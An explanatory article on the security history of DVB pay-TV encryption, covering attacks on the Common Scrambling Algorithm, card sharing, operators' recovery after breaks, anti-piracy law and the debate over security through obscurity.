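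Simpson and colleagues' analysis reduced the stream cipher's internal state to 89 bits, from 103 in the earlier paper, and they concluded that this was small enough for some general-purpose attacks to apply. They judged the most feasible of these to be of limited use because it recovered the cipher's state at one moment and not the key, so an attacker would have to start again after every key change. They did not analyze the block cipher, the CSA's other layer.

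*Fault attack on the DVB Common Scrambling Algorithm* (Wirt, 2004) targets the block cipher instead. In a fault attack, the attacker makes a working device miscalculate and learns about its key from the errors. Wirt pointed out that the designers had apparently combined two ciphers for a larger safety margin but had given both the same key, so recovering the key from one also breaks the other. This is a fair criticism of the design, but the attack posed little threat to broadcasters because it requires physical control of a device that already holds the key. Tews and colleagues later wrote that none of these earlier attacks worked in a real-life scenario.

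People closer to the industry agreed. In 2007 Kuntze and Schmidt, in *Protection of DVB Systems by Trusted Computing*, wrote that the CSA had been revealed some time before but was still not broken. The consultancy Farncombe reached the same judgement in October 2009. Its view carries some weight because it was arguing at the time that DVB should scrap the CSA, and a known break would have been its best argument.

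### The 48-bit keys

Tews, Wälde and Weiner presented the first practical attack on the cipher itself in 2011. It relied mainly on how broadcasters used the CSA. The control word is 64 bits long, but at many stations 16 of those bits were a checksum, calculated from the other 48 so that equipment could detect errors. Anyone who guessed those 48 bits could calculate the rest, so the key had only 48 bits of entropy (bits that an attacker could not predict).

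The difference is larger than it sounds, because each missing bit halves the number of possible keys:

- A 64-bit key has 2^64 possible values, about 18 quintillion.
- A 48-bit key has 2^48 possible values, about 281 trillion.
- The first number is 2^16, or 65,536, times the second.

Tews and colleagues thought that small companies and even individuals could manage 2^48 trials. But the stations they monitored changed their keys every 7 to 10 seconds, so a search from scratch would still take far too long for live television. They showed how to do most of the computation in advance. This preparation would take years on a single PC, or less time with more machines, but afterwards an ordinary PC could find a control word within seconds. The attack would work regardless of which vendor's smart card had supplied the control word.

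They tested this on a small scale, doing only a fraction of the preparation. They tried to recover 23,419 random keys and succeeded with 1,057, or about 4.5%, which they said matched their expectations. This partial experiment supported their calculations for the full attack, which they did not run. The attack would also have worked better during some programmes than others, so a pirate could not have used it to sell uninterrupted television.

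They concluded that the CSA was useless wherever someone needed real confidentiality, which matters because DVB networks also carry private data. They thought it might still protect entertainment, since a pirate has little use for a method that recovers less than 99% of a broadcast and cannot produce a counterfeit card. Some stations set a key by hand and kept it for a long time, which left them more exposed because an attacker who took half an hour to find the key could go on using it.

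The use of short keys was already public. Tews and colleagues found it mentioned in a 2006 version of the English Wikipedia article, and Kuntze and Schmidt had remarked in passing that the cipher used only six of the control word's eight bytes. But the earlier cryptanalysis that Tews and colleagues reviewed did not mention the short keys. Those researchers had been studying the algorithm, and this weakness lay in how the stations chose their keys.

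Broadcasters could have fixed the problem without changing any receivers. Tews and colleagues suggested a small change to the broadcaster's scrambling equipment that would remove the data the attack relied on. Without that change, if attackers' precomputed tables became public, a broadcaster could still check each new control word against them and discard any that the tables would reveal. Such repairs are much cheaper than replacing millions of smart cards, as happened after the worst card breaks.

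The most obvious repair was to make all 64 bits of the key unpredictable. This would have made the attack 65,536 times slower and put it out of reach of anyone with a small budget. Tews and colleagues did not recommend it, because they could not tell whether some receivers would reject a key with the wrong checksum. They also could not find out whether the checksum was part of the specification or a result of export restrictions on cryptography. The people who had signed the non-disclosure agreement could presumably have answered both questions. Nine years after the leak made the cipher available to attackers, the confidentiality of the official document was still hindering people who wanted to repair it.

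### What secrecy contributed

The leak did help Tews and colleagues, who could not have prepared their attack in software without the details that came out in 2002. Secrecy therefore gave broadcasters' short keys some protection during the cipher's first eight years. Broadcasters may not have needed much, since computers were slower then and the smart card was an easier target for pirates. Tews and colleagues surveyed the practical attacks on DVB encryption that were publicly known before theirs, and all of those attacks targeted the cards and the delivery of keys.

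But secrecy also kept independent cryptographers from examining the system during the same eight years, when changing the key format would have been easiest. A reviewer in 1994 would probably have objected that a quarter of the key was predictable. Every year after that, broadcasters and manufacturers installed more equipment that might depend on the checksum.

The cipher roughly met its designers' target of ten years, which ended in 2004, two years after the leak. The practical attack came in 2011. ETSI was still fairly relaxed in 2013, when it wrote that the CSA was not expected to provide adequate security for another ten years and should not be used in new internet television services except for compatibility with old equipment.

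Cisco, which was selling the replacement, described version 1 of the CSA as "commercially hacked" and expected version 2 to last less than a decade. The version numbers are confusing because ETSI's 2013 specification calls the 1994 cipher CSA1, while Sisvel's licence covers CSA2. Cisco may have been distinguishing the 48-bit keys from the full 64-bit ones, which would fit the results of Tews and colleagues.

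### Card sharing

Card sharing did much more damage than cryptanalysis, and it didn't require breaking the cipher. DVB expected a stolen control word to expire before anyone could use it elsewhere, but this depended on the limits of home communications. The amount of data was never an obstacle, since a 64-bit key that changes every 7 to 10 seconds amounts to fewer than ten bits per second. But each key has to arrive in time to descramble the picture, for as long as someone is watching, and few households in 1994 had an always-on connection. The writer John McCormac had described the technique by 1996, and people in the trade named it after him. Ordinary homes then took about a decade to acquire the equipment that made card sharing a business.

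Farncombe, writing from the industry's side, reported that people at first shared control words within a home or among friends, and that only dedicated hackers had the skill to do it. By 2009, it said, commercial networks were running servers around the world and selling access to every major market. It found one website advertising European satellite channels from £20 a month, but could not verify the site's claims.

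Card sharing did not require knowledge of the CSA, because every DVB receiver already contained a licensed descrambling chip. If the algorithm had stayed secret, card sharing would have worked just as well on those receivers. The leak helped only slightly, by letting people descramble on a computer instead.

The cipher's standardisation mattered far more than its publication. A descrambler accepts a control word whether it came from the viewer's own card or a stranger's, and every operator's boxes use the same chip. Control words from one hacked receiver could therefore work in all of that operator's receivers, in a rival operator's, and in boxes sold in shops. Farncombe stressed that an operator could lose viewers this way even if its own access system was secure.

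DVB had wanted a common cipher partly to prevent operators from becoming tied to one vendor, but by 2009 the common design was also giving the biggest vendors of access systems an advantage in security. Operators can make control words harder to steal by using receivers whose chips protect them, but a chip manufacturer will produce a special design only for a large customer. According to Farncombe, the leading vendors could order such chips and most of the others had to take standard ones.

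Farncombe proposed a standard set of software components that each operator could configure differently, with the receiver and the source of the control words checking each other's identity. It preferred this to having each vendor go back to a private cipher, because every receiver would then work with only one access system. Farncombe wanted operators to keep their configurations secret, or at least hard to copy. If one leaked, that operator could change it, and other operators' receivers would be unaffected. Farncombe sold advice on pay-TV security and so stood to benefit if operators were worried, but its description of the weakness follows directly from how DVB had designed the system.

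### CSA3 and the open alternative

By then DVB had already chosen a successor, CSA3, which its steering board approved on 11 April 2007. ETSI's *Support for use of the DVB Scrambling Algorithm version 3* (2014) describes it in outline. Its 128-bit control word is too long to find by exhaustive search. One of its two ciphers is a variation of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the United States government published in 2001 and anyone may use. DVB keeps the other, the "eXtended emulation Resistant Cipher" (XRC), confidential. CSA3 prepares its internal keys with part of IDEA-NXT, a published cipher that independent experts have assessed, combined with a secret S-box made only for CSA3.

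CSA3 is a compromise between open and secret design. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, it should remain secure even when XRC and the S-box are known, but outsiders cannot yet check whether it would. The AES component is encouraging, though decades of public work on standard AES do not automatically apply to a variation of it. Tews and colleagues recommended CSA3 as a good long-term solution but said in the same passage that they could not evaluate its strength because the design was not open.

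The secret cipher is called "emulation resistant", meaning that it is hard to imitate in software, which suggests another purpose for hiding it. The secret parts prevent anyone from building a descrambler, in software or hardware, without signing a licence. ETSI uses this control to set licence terms that have little to do with cryptography. Manufacturers may implement CSA3 only in hardware, and they must name a person responsible for anti-piracy matters and certify every year how many receivers or components they have made. A receiver on public sale must either come with full descrambling through a licensed vendor's access system or have its CSA3 function disabled.

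That last condition seems to be aimed at card sharing. Farncombe's example was the Dreambox, a receiver that could lawfully include a CSA descrambler and that customers of card-sharing services used to watch channels without paying. Under the CSA3 licence, a manufacturer could sell such a box with a working descrambler only if it also had a licensed access system. CSA3's longer key does not prevent card sharing, since a 128-bit control word is as easy to pass on as a 64-bit one. In this respect, secrecy is more plausibly useful in CSA3 than it was in the original CSA. But this depends on the secret parts of CSA3 staying secret, and those of the original became public after the FreeDec program was released in 2002.

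Farncombe thought the effort "misses the point", because the existing cipher was unbroken and the control words were the problem. It also predicted that by the time a major operator had replaced all its receivers, pirates would be distributing CSA3 devices. After the 2011 attack, the case for longer keys was stronger than Farncombe had allowed, but its complaint about slow replacement was justified. In January 2017, almost ten years after the approval, the vendors Irdeto and Harmonic announced what they called the world's first integrated and proven CSA3 product, according to Advanced Television's *Irdeto, Harmonic team for CSA3 solution* (2017).

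The announcement presented the product as a way to launch formats such as ultra-high-definition 4K. Cisco said that all the major film studios required 128-bit encryption for their 4K material. Operators who wanted those films in 4K therefore needed something stronger than the CSA, whether or not anyone was attacking it. New 4K services also tend to need new receivers, so an operator could introduce CSA3 with those receivers and leave its older channels unchanged.

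There seems to be no public count of the channels or receivers that use CSA3, so it is uncertain how far it had spread by 2025 and 2026. Sisvel licenses both CSA3 and the 1994 cipher and charges the same for each, including €32 for every scrambler sold. It would have little reason to keep offering the older cipher if manufacturers no longer needed it. Most likely, CSA3 protects some newer and more valuable services, while the 1994 cipher still scrambles many ordinary channels.

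DVB has also specified a cipher with no secret parts. Farncombe mentioned in 2009 that a DVB group was considering software-based algorithms for television delivered over the internet. ETSI's 2013 specification contains one, the Common IPTV Software-oriented Scrambling Algorithm (CISSA), which uses standard AES with a 128-bit key. The document gives the full method and includes worked examples for programmers to check their results against. It also warns of ways an attacker might extract a key from a careless implementation, and says that new ones are expected to appear.

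| | CSA | CSA3 | CISSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Approved 1994 | Approved 2007 | Published 2013 |
| Control word | 64 bits, of which many stations used only 48 unpredictably | 128 bits | 128 bits |
| Design | Secret until 2002 | Partly secret | Public |
| Meant to run in | Dedicated chips | Dedicated chips | Software or chips |

The same ETSI document thus offers operators two ciphers, one that only licensees may read in full and one that anyone can download, and treats both as suitable for paid television. The choice depends on the equipment. A satellite operator that supplies its own receivers can require a particular chip. Internet television has to reach computers and phones, where the cipher must run well in software and users can reverse-engineer any program the operator distributes. In that setting, DVB gave up on hiding the cipher and relied on keeping the keys secret.

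## How did broadcasters recover after a break?

When a smart card's security was broken, a pay-TV operator lost revenue until it fixed the problem. It usually had the means to do so, because it could still send data to every receiver and knew where its paying customers lived. Renewability is engineers' term for the ability to replace a compromised part quickly and cheaply. BSkyB noted in its 2007 annual filing that customers owned their satellite equipment, except for certain items such as the smart card and some of the software. Those were also the parts BSkyB was most likely to have to change.

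Two of the best-documented recoveries were outside DVB, on BSkyB's analogue service and at the American broadcaster DirecTV. The economics were much the same as in DVB, because these systems also relied on a cheap card in an expensive receiver.

### Key changes and countermeasures

The cheapest responses were sent over the air, so operators did not have to post anything to customers. An operator could change a key, which made counterfeit cards useless until pirates found the new key, or broadcast a countermeasure, a signal designed to disable pirate cards and leave genuine ones working. The effect could be very brief against pirates who already understood the card. In 1993 and 1994 pirates reportedly answered BSkyB's minor countermeasures within minutes and sent updates to dealers across Europe within hours. A stronger countermeasure in the summer of 1994 held them up for weeks.

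The most famous countermeasure came from DirecTV, which could rewrite the software on its cards through the receiver. In the 1990s it broadcast programs that searched for altered cards and damaged them, and pirates responded by locking their cards against changes. According to The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001), DirecTV then began adding a few bytes of data at a time to its older "H" cards, and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them. Pirates had to install the data themselves to keep watching. By November 2000, after 63 updates, they had realised that the pieces formed a working program. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV used that program to write an endless loop into a part of the hacked cards' memory that nobody could rewrite, and pirates called the day Black Sunday.

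Nobody outside DirecTV knows how many cards it disabled. Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* quoted a company spokesman calling the operation "by far our most successful effort" and reported a pirate website's estimate that it had hit 75 to 80% of hacked cards. The most widely repeated figures, 100,000 cards and 98% of pirates, come from an anonymous account in Slashdot's *DirecTV's Secret War On Hackers*, which attributed them only to "some". Other reports range from "thousands" of cards in The Register to "tens of thousands" in a 2008 *Wired* article, quoted in Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack*, and "hundreds of thousands" in Keough's *DirecTV Gets Aggressive on Signal Theft*.

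The Slashdot figures are hard to reconcile with other estimates. If 100,000 cards were 98% of the total, there were only about 102,000 pirates. Bob Scherman, editor of the trade magazine Satellite Business News, told Keough later that year that 500,000 people in the United States and Canada were stealing satellite television. Some of them were presumably stealing from EchoStar or using newer cards, so the 98% figure could be right only for DirecTV's H cards.

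The effect was temporary. Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back* reported that hackers expected to need weeks to find a workaround, and *Wired* later wrote that the kill "didn't last long". Pirates who used a PC to imitate a card reportedly lost nothing. Robert Mercer, a DirecTV spokesman, called countermeasures "a short-term solution".

Countermeasures made piracy more expensive. According to Keough, a hacked card cost $150 to $300, and repairing one after a countermeasure could cost as much again. Scherman thought a viewer who had paid for both could have bought the service legitimately. Even a countermeasure that pirates could undo within weeks might therefore win customers, because it made the illegal service less reliable and removed much of its price advantage.

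### What a new card cost

Once pirates had a card's algorithms as well as its keys, the lasting remedy was to replace the card. BSkyB's 1994 replacement reportedly cost £21 million, or about £8.40 for each of its roughly 2.5 million subscribers. BSkyB began posting the new cards in February and switched over on 18 May, when the existing pirate cards stopped working. On 20 June, someone auctioned the new card's code at a London hotel. Pirates had working code again after about a month, though further countermeasures made it harder to use.

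BSkyB originally planned to change its cards every three to six months, so that pirates would have little time to study each one. It let the interval grow, apparently because changing cards that often would, by its own estimates, have cost more than the piracy did. In a court statement, BSkyB put its losses to piracy between 1 January and 18 May 1994 at £2.25 million and 50,000 subscribers. That is about £6 million a year, so a new set of cards would have had to stop all piracy for three and a half years to pay for itself.

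A contemporary estimate put the number of pirate cards in Britain at 300,000, six times the number of subscribers BSkyB had lost. If every pirate card had replaced a subscription, the loss would have been about £36 million a year, and replacing the cards would have paid for itself in seven months. The actual loss depends on how many pirates would otherwise have subscribed. Sound & Vision, discussing DirecTV's losses, called it unlikely that freeloaders would ever have paid. If that is right, an operator could reasonably tolerate a good deal of piracy before replacing its cards.

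DirecTV treated card replacement as a regular expense. In April 2002 it began its third card change in nearly eight years and said the system was built on "the concept of renewable security", as Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002) reported. Customers had three weeks to activate the new card. The company planned to send more than 15 million cards in six months, according to Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*. Each card cost less than $10, and with postage, printing and customer support the replacement would cost "several tens of millions of dollars".

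DirecTV also took card design away from its supplier, NDS. Its engineers could then start work on the next card without first asking a vendor for the change and negotiating a fee. Before EchoStar was forced to replace its own cards, it seems to have expected them to last longer. In the 2008 trial between EchoStar and NDS, NDS's lawyer reminded the jury of testimony that EchoStar's chief executive thought the hardware should "last forever", according to Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty*.

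Zetter (2008) wrote in *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All* that by May 2008 satellite piracy in the United States had "greatly diminished" from its peak seven to ten years earlier. DirecTV had grown from more than 10 million subscribers in 2002 to more than 17 million. New cards probably contributed to the decline in piracy, but it is hard to say how much because DirecTV was also prosecuting dealers and suing viewers in those years.

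### Reducing the number of cards to replace

The cost of a card change depends on how many cards share the leaked secret. Kuhn thought the smart cards of the 1990s unsuitable for holding global secrets. His key-pool scheme instead gives each card 10 of 300 keys, which could save an operator money because only genuine cards whose 10 keys have all been exposed need replacing. If pirates open C cards, the share of genuine cards that need replacing is (1 − (1 − 1/30)^C)^10.

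With one global key, opening a single card would mean replacing all of them. For an operator with a million subscribers and a cost of $10 a card, roughly what EchoStar paid, that is $10 million however few cards the pirates open. The key pool's cost starts near zero and rises with the number of cards opened:

| Cards opened by pirates | Genuine cards to replace | Cost with the key pool | Cost with one global key |
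|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 4 | $40 | $10 million |
| 20 | About 800 (0.08%) | $8,000 | $10 million |
| 40 | About 51,000 (5%) | $510,000 | $10 million |
| 100 | About 710,000 (71%) | $7.1 million | $10 million |

Doubling the number of opened cards from 20 to 40 multiplies the overhead by more than sixty, so the scheme suits an operator that notices a break early. The operator also has to find out which keys the pirates hold, usually by buying and examining their products. The scheme protects only keys, so it would not have helped against card sharing or a flaw that let pirates reprogram genuine cards. Kuhn calculated these figures rather than drawing them from an operator's experience, but the arithmetic is sound if the keys are spread randomly among the cards.

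### Binding cards to receivers

Operators could also make each card work with only one receiver. The card encrypts the control word with a key that only the two share, so a control word copied from the link between them is useless in any other receiver. Binding cards to receivers complicates a card change. DirecTV customers with several receivers, for example, had to put each of the 2002 cards in the receiver it was meant for. Binding also works only if the receivers already contain secret keys of their own, and it did not end card sharing, as BSkyB found after changing its cards in 2009.

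Recovery costs more if pirates break the receiver instead of the card. NAGRA's *Cardless Without Compromise Part 1* (2016), a white paper from Kudelski's pay-TV security business, warned that even a new smart card would probably not repair a system whose receiver chip had failed, because the chip does the descrambling. The operator would usually have to replace the receivers. NAGRA was advertising its own way around this problem, but the danger is real. Operators had put the parts they expected pirates to break in a cheap card, and binding made security depend partly on secrets in the expensive receiver again.

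### Watching the pirate market

DirecTV could not detect hacked cards remotely. Its receivers sent back only billing information, by telephone, and pirates could unplug the phone line. So the company looked for pirates where they sold their products, a practice Kuhn said would become routine for any operator of such a system.

Keough described what this involved in 2001. DirecTV's Office of Signal Integrity had ten people, a network of private investigators and three law firms on retainer. Its head, a former FBI agent, would not disclose the budget. Engineers studied how seized cards were programmed and designed countermeasures. Investigators also took distributors' customer lists, which led them to individual viewers. BSkyB had less continuity. It reportedly closed its security department in March 1993, about three months before pirates developed a full counterfeit of the card it was then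 using.

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, in a passage that NAGRA quoted, explained why monitoring the market suits copyright protection. Someone who breaks a system for private use may go unnoticed, but also does little damage. Pirates need a black market to do serious damage, and the owner can notice one. Barak concluded that a system protected by obscured software should be "planned to fail", meaning that its owner can easily replace it. He would use such protection only where a breach could not be catastrophic.

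Pay television met that last condition fairly well. A pirate who watched Saturday's film without paying did not stop the operator from selling Sunday's football match. Keough's article put theft at about 3% of the American satellite market. At that level of loss, an operator had time to prepare its next card, although losses could be far worse for a weak company or in a market like Italy's.

### Anti-piracy law

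In the early 1990s European countries generally protected only their own channels, so dealers could legally sell counterfeit BSkyB cards in most of Europe outside the United Kingdom. BSkyB sued an Irish dealer for copying its card software and lost, because it had shown only that the dealer's cards unscrambled the same channels as its own, which different software could also have done.

The European Union's Conditional Access Directive (98/84/EC), adopted in November 1998, was meant to close these gaps. It required member states to prohibit the commercial manufacture, import, sale, rental, possession, installation and advertising of "illicit devices", which it defined as equipment or software designed or adapted to give unauthorised access to a protected service. It left private possession to national law. The directive was therefore aimed more at dealers than at viewers, and it gave operators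 little legal recourse against a researcher who studied a card without selling anything.

American law was broader. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in October 1998, prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, whether or not anyone profits. It also prohibits supplying tools for doing so. A first offence committed wilfully and for profit can bring five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. The act has an exception for encryption research, but researchers must first make a good-faith effort to get permission, and a court may consider how they published their results. Older communications law already prohibited unauthorised reception of satellite television, so prosecutors and operators did not depend on the new act.

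Operators and prosecutors won many cases. In 2000 the Department of Justice announced four guilty pleas and six further felony charges in an investigation of DirecTV card piracy. SpaceDaily's *DirecTV Files Federal Suit Against Satellite Piracy Ring* reported that DirecTV had won two court judgments, of $34 million and $19 million. But Mercer complained to Keough in 2001 that sellers advertised openly and set up stalls at electronics trade shows. Much of the development work took place in Canada, where selling hacked DirecTV cards was not then a crime, according to The Register.

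DirecTV also filed more than 100 lawsuits against individual viewers in 2001. Its letters to suspects demanded about $2,400 and a promise not to steal the signal again. Scherman thought the company was trying to send a message, because it could not afford to pursue 100,000 consumers. Some customers were probably frightened into paying or giving up, but the dealers' behaviour suggests that the law mainly raised the cost of piracy rather than stopping it.

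The evidence that American law deterred researchers is clearer. In April 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a conference paper on the weaknesses of a music-protection scheme after the recording industry warned them by letter of possible legal action under the act. They presented it that August, after going to court. DirecTV also sued people who had bought general-purpose smart-card programmers, which have legitimate uses. In 2004, after talks with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, the company agreed to stop suing people merely for owning them. Since 2015 the Library of Congress has granted a renewable exemption for good-faith security research, but it does not cover distributing tools.

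European cryptographers kept publishing on the Common Scrambling Algorithm after the 1998 directive took effect. This suggests that research can continue under a law against trade in pirate devices, though some researchers may have avoided the subject without saying so.

### Piracy in 2025 and 2026

No official source seems to count card sharing separately. European authorities now concentrate on illegal IPTV, in which pirates sell channels as internet streams. Pirates can copy the picture after a legitimate receiver has unscrambled it, so their customers need neither a card nor a control word.

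Authorities cannot measure illegal IPTV directly either. The European Commission's *Assessment of the effects of Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/1018* (2025) relied on the number of visits to websites where customers sign up. Visits appeared to fall after a peak in early 2025, but the Commission warned that this did not necessarily mean less piracy, since existing customers do not have to sign up again. It also cited a survey by the research firm Mediavision, which found that more than 1.5 million Nordic households subscribed to illegal IPTV in spring 2025, 16% more than a year earlier.

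Piracy through ordinary websites is easier to track. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*, by Bornas Cayuela (2026), an official of the EU Intellectual Property Office, reports an average of 9.2 visits to pirate sites per internet user per month in 2024, down from 10.2 in 2023. These figures include films, music, publications and software, but television accounted for half of the 2023 total. For IPTV, the office had "no data on actual consumption", so it ran simulations that assumed 5, 10 or 15% of visitors to the sign-up sites became customers.

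Official views of the trend conflict. The Commission reported the office's finding that piracy was rising overall, with growth in IPTV and apps. Europol, the EU's police agency, had predicted in March 2025 that demand would fall, but TorrentFreak's *Europol Predicts Drop in Online Piracy* pointed out that Europol had cited five-year-old data. The IPTV evidence makes the Commission's account more convincing for paid television.

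Police figures show the scale of enforcement better than the scale of piracy. *Europol claims major anti-piracy success* (Mann, 2026) reports that an international operation between September 2025 and April 2026 led to 29 arrests, broke up nine criminal groups and removed more than 27,000 web addresses. Over five days in November 2025, investigators disrupted 57 illegal services and traced €26 million in cryptocurrency payments, according to *Europol unmasks crypto trail in €26m illegal IPTV crackdown across 11 nations* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The same article cites estimates by the Audiovisual Anti-Piracy Alliance, which represents the industry, that 60 million Europeans use illegal IPTV and that the industry loses €4.83 billion a year.

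The Commission's recommendation on live events relies on copyright law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It encourages internet companies to remove illegal streams quickly. The Commission found that online platforms usually responded to rights holders' notices, but other hosting companies often did not, and most illegal streams stayed up until the event was over. Removing a stream the next morning does little to help the broadcaster, because a football match loses most of its value within two hours.

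### Did secrecy buy useful time?

Vendors argued that hiding their designs gave operators time to respond. NAGRA made this case in its 2016 paper, which compared its own chip design with a published ETSI standard that also protects the control word on its way to the descrambler. NAGRA called the standard more vulnerable because anyone can read it and because one successful attack would affect every operator that used it. It also quoted a review of its product by the consultancy Farncombe, which found that proprietary algorithms made a useful attack harder and less likely. NAGRA sold the proprietary design and chose the quotation, so neither its argument nor the quotation is independent evidence.

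Only one of NAGRA's two reasons is a benefit of secrecy itself, namely that pirates need time to work out an unknown design. The other is that a break in a shared design affects many operators. This is true even if the design is secret, as the leak of the Common Scrambling Algorithm showed, and operators could avoid the risk by using several different published designs.

The delay ranged from a few days for BSkyB's obscure programming to eight years for the Common Scrambling Algorithm. With smart cards, pirates also had to get past physical defences, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the delay.

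A delay was more useful when the operator could issue its next card soon. The 1994 card stayed secure for about a month, but BSkyB was changing cards roughly once a year. That card cost £21 million for its single month of security. Its successor, the tenth card, provided six months of near-total security. If it also cost £21 million, as observers expected at the time, that was £3.5 million a month. NAGRA advised operators of systems likely to come under attack to allow for security updates every few months.

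## When does hiding a design make a system safer?

Hiding a design slows attackers, as it did for several pay-TV vendors, but the owner also loses the help of people who would have found and reported flaws. That loss is easy to overlook because nobody can list the flaws they would have found. Security experts have mostly judged this trade-off from experience, though several researchers have tried to model it since 2002.

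### Extra work for the attacker

As even Hall and colleagues accept, a hidden design can make an attack harder. Some attackers will give up or choose an easier target.

Official guidance accepts obscurity as a complement to other defences, as in *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, by Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues for the American standards agency NIST. NIST's *Guide to General Server Security* (Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy, 2008) advises that a system's security should not depend on the secrecy of its implementation. *Reliance on Security Through Obscurity*, an entry in the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of common software weaknesses (CWE), describes a protection as weak if knowing its algorithms or key data is enough to defeat it, but says obscurity can still be "one small part of defense in depth".

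A commentary from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, supports secrecy more strongly. Its author thinks that obscurity works in many cases, and that people who publish flaws to force a repair often harm the public they claim to defend. Even so, the author advises vendors not to make secrecy their main protection. They should build in several layers so that the system can survive the publication of a flaw until a repair is ready, but few makers of consumer systems do this.

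### What the owner loses

Bellovin and Bush (2002), two internet engineers at AT&T, made the best-known case against secrecy in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*. They argued that hiding weaknesses makes repair less likely and attacks more likely. In parts of the hacker world, people gain status by sharing flaws, so attackers learn of them quickly. If security professionals keep quiet, they mostly keep other defenders ignorant. Their example was a weakness in the domain name system, the internet's address book. They believed that attackers had known about it long before most defenders did, and that secrecy had probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection.

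Bellovin and Bush were writing about known flaws, but a vendor can keep its design secret while repairing every flaw it learns of. In practice, secrecy about designs and secrecy about flaws tend to go together. Outsiders cannot report flaws in a design they have never seen, and a vendor who expects nobody to look has less reason to repair flaws quickly. Bellovin and Bush did accept brief secrecy about a flaw, to give the manufacturer time to prepare and test a repair.

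Ross Anderson wrote in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005) that the security vendors he had dealt with preferred to keep quiet about bugs and fixed them only when forced to, for example by television publicity. One vendor spent the entire grace period before publication arguing about which department was to blame. Anderson also cited a study of IBM's mainframe software, which found that the company fixed a bug the eighth time someone reported it. These examples suggest that private reports often achieve little without the threat of publication, though they don't prove that owners of open systems fix bugs faster.

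A lack of reported attacks can also mislead a system's owner. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine customers' PINs for about 20 years before researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Researchers soon found many more, and in Anderson's judgement the attacks left the technology largely ineffective. The processors had looked secure mainly because few people outside the payment industry had examined them, even though some of the manuals were available online. The same may be true of DigiCipher 2, the North American system that went 15 years without a public break.

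The banks' experience also shows that available information may go unread. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open source code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. To get designs studied, NIST holds competitions for new cryptographic standards, in which every candidate's design must be public and researchers compete to break it. Companies then use the winning designs inside products whose other parts stay secret. An owner can therefore decide for each component whether to keep it secret, as DVB did when it combined a variation of a public cipher with a secret one in CSA3.

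### Swire's two questions

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, noticed that experts in different fields followed opposite slogans. Computer scientists said "there is no security through obscurity," while soldiers said "loose lips sink ships." In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) explained the difference by asking how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers give four cases.

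| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: disclose | Public domain: disclosure changes little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: weigh the two effects | Military: keep the secret |

Whether hiding a design makes a system safer depends largely on how often attackers can try. A hidden defence works best against a first attack, because afterwards the attackers know about it. An army may get only one chance to storm a base, but someone attacking a firewall, a cipher or a mass-market program can easily probe it many times and learn something each time. Swire therefore expected secrecy to work less well for computers than for armies.

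Pay-TV cards were extremely easy to probe. Pirates could buy as many as they needed and study them at home without being detected. But surprise helped DirecTV on Black Sunday, because its hidden program needed to work only once.

Swire thought disclosure helped defenders most when there were many independent users, no private way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody with the authority to make them all install a repair. A pay-TV operator, by contrast, could change a key or switch off an old card without explaining anything to its customers. Publishing a card's design would not have helped distribute repairs, so it would have helped the operator only if outsiders found flaws that the vendor had missed.

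Swire's model is hard to apply because an owner must estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. The security writer Adam Shostack warned in *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) that an owner who guesses too low will wrongly expect attackers to need weeks, and will make bad decisions as a result. Swire agreed that the estimate was often difficult. The designers of BSkyB's ninth card may have guessed too low when they relied on obscure code.

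Shostack also pointed out that attackers trade information in an underground market, and that outsiders cannot easily tell how well it works. Attackers do not need complete information either, because they can often work out the rest by trial and error. Swire replied that, to the extent this was true, there was less reason to withhold a flaw from the public.

A company may also keep a design secret to hinder its rivals, even if publishing it would make the product more secure. Swire treated this competitive motive separately from security in his 2006 follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. Outsiders who hear only the security argument should therefore ask what else the company gains from secrecy.

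### Anderson's equivalence

In 2002 Anderson proved that, under the standard assumptions of reliability theory, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally, so it makes no difference to security in the long run.

The theory treats each attempt to make a system fail as a test. Testers find the most obvious bugs first, and the developer removes them. After t tests, the chance that the next one exposes a security failure is roughly

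K / t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing therefore makes a failure about ten times less likely.

Suppose the owner hides the source code, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. If λ is 5, a bug that took 10 minutes to find takes 50, for attackers and testers alike. Anderson cited an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. Each attempt by an attacker is λ times less likely to succeed, but t tests by friendly testers remove only as many bugs as t/λ tests would with the source code. The failure rate is therefore K/(t/λ), divided by λ for the attacker's extra difficulty. The two λs cancel, leaving K/t, the same rate as when the source code is open.

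Anderson thought the vendor of a large commercial product could do little to avoid the cancellation by giving its own testers full access and hiding the code from everyone else. A few dozen employees might test the product for months, but tens of thousands of customers then use it without the source code and report what goes wrong. The customers' testing soon outweighs the employees', even if λ is as high as 100.

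Pay-TV vendors had no comparable group of helpful outsiders. Most people who studied a card closely wanted to sell what they found, so the vendor's own laboratory did most of the testing that led to repairs. Here the λs do not cancel. If the vendor has done all the useful testing itself, with full access, hiding the design makes a pirate's attempt λ times less likely to succeed. By the same formula, publishing would be better only if it attracted friendly outsiders who did more than λ − 1 times as much testing as the vendor's staff, which is more than four times as much when λ is 5.

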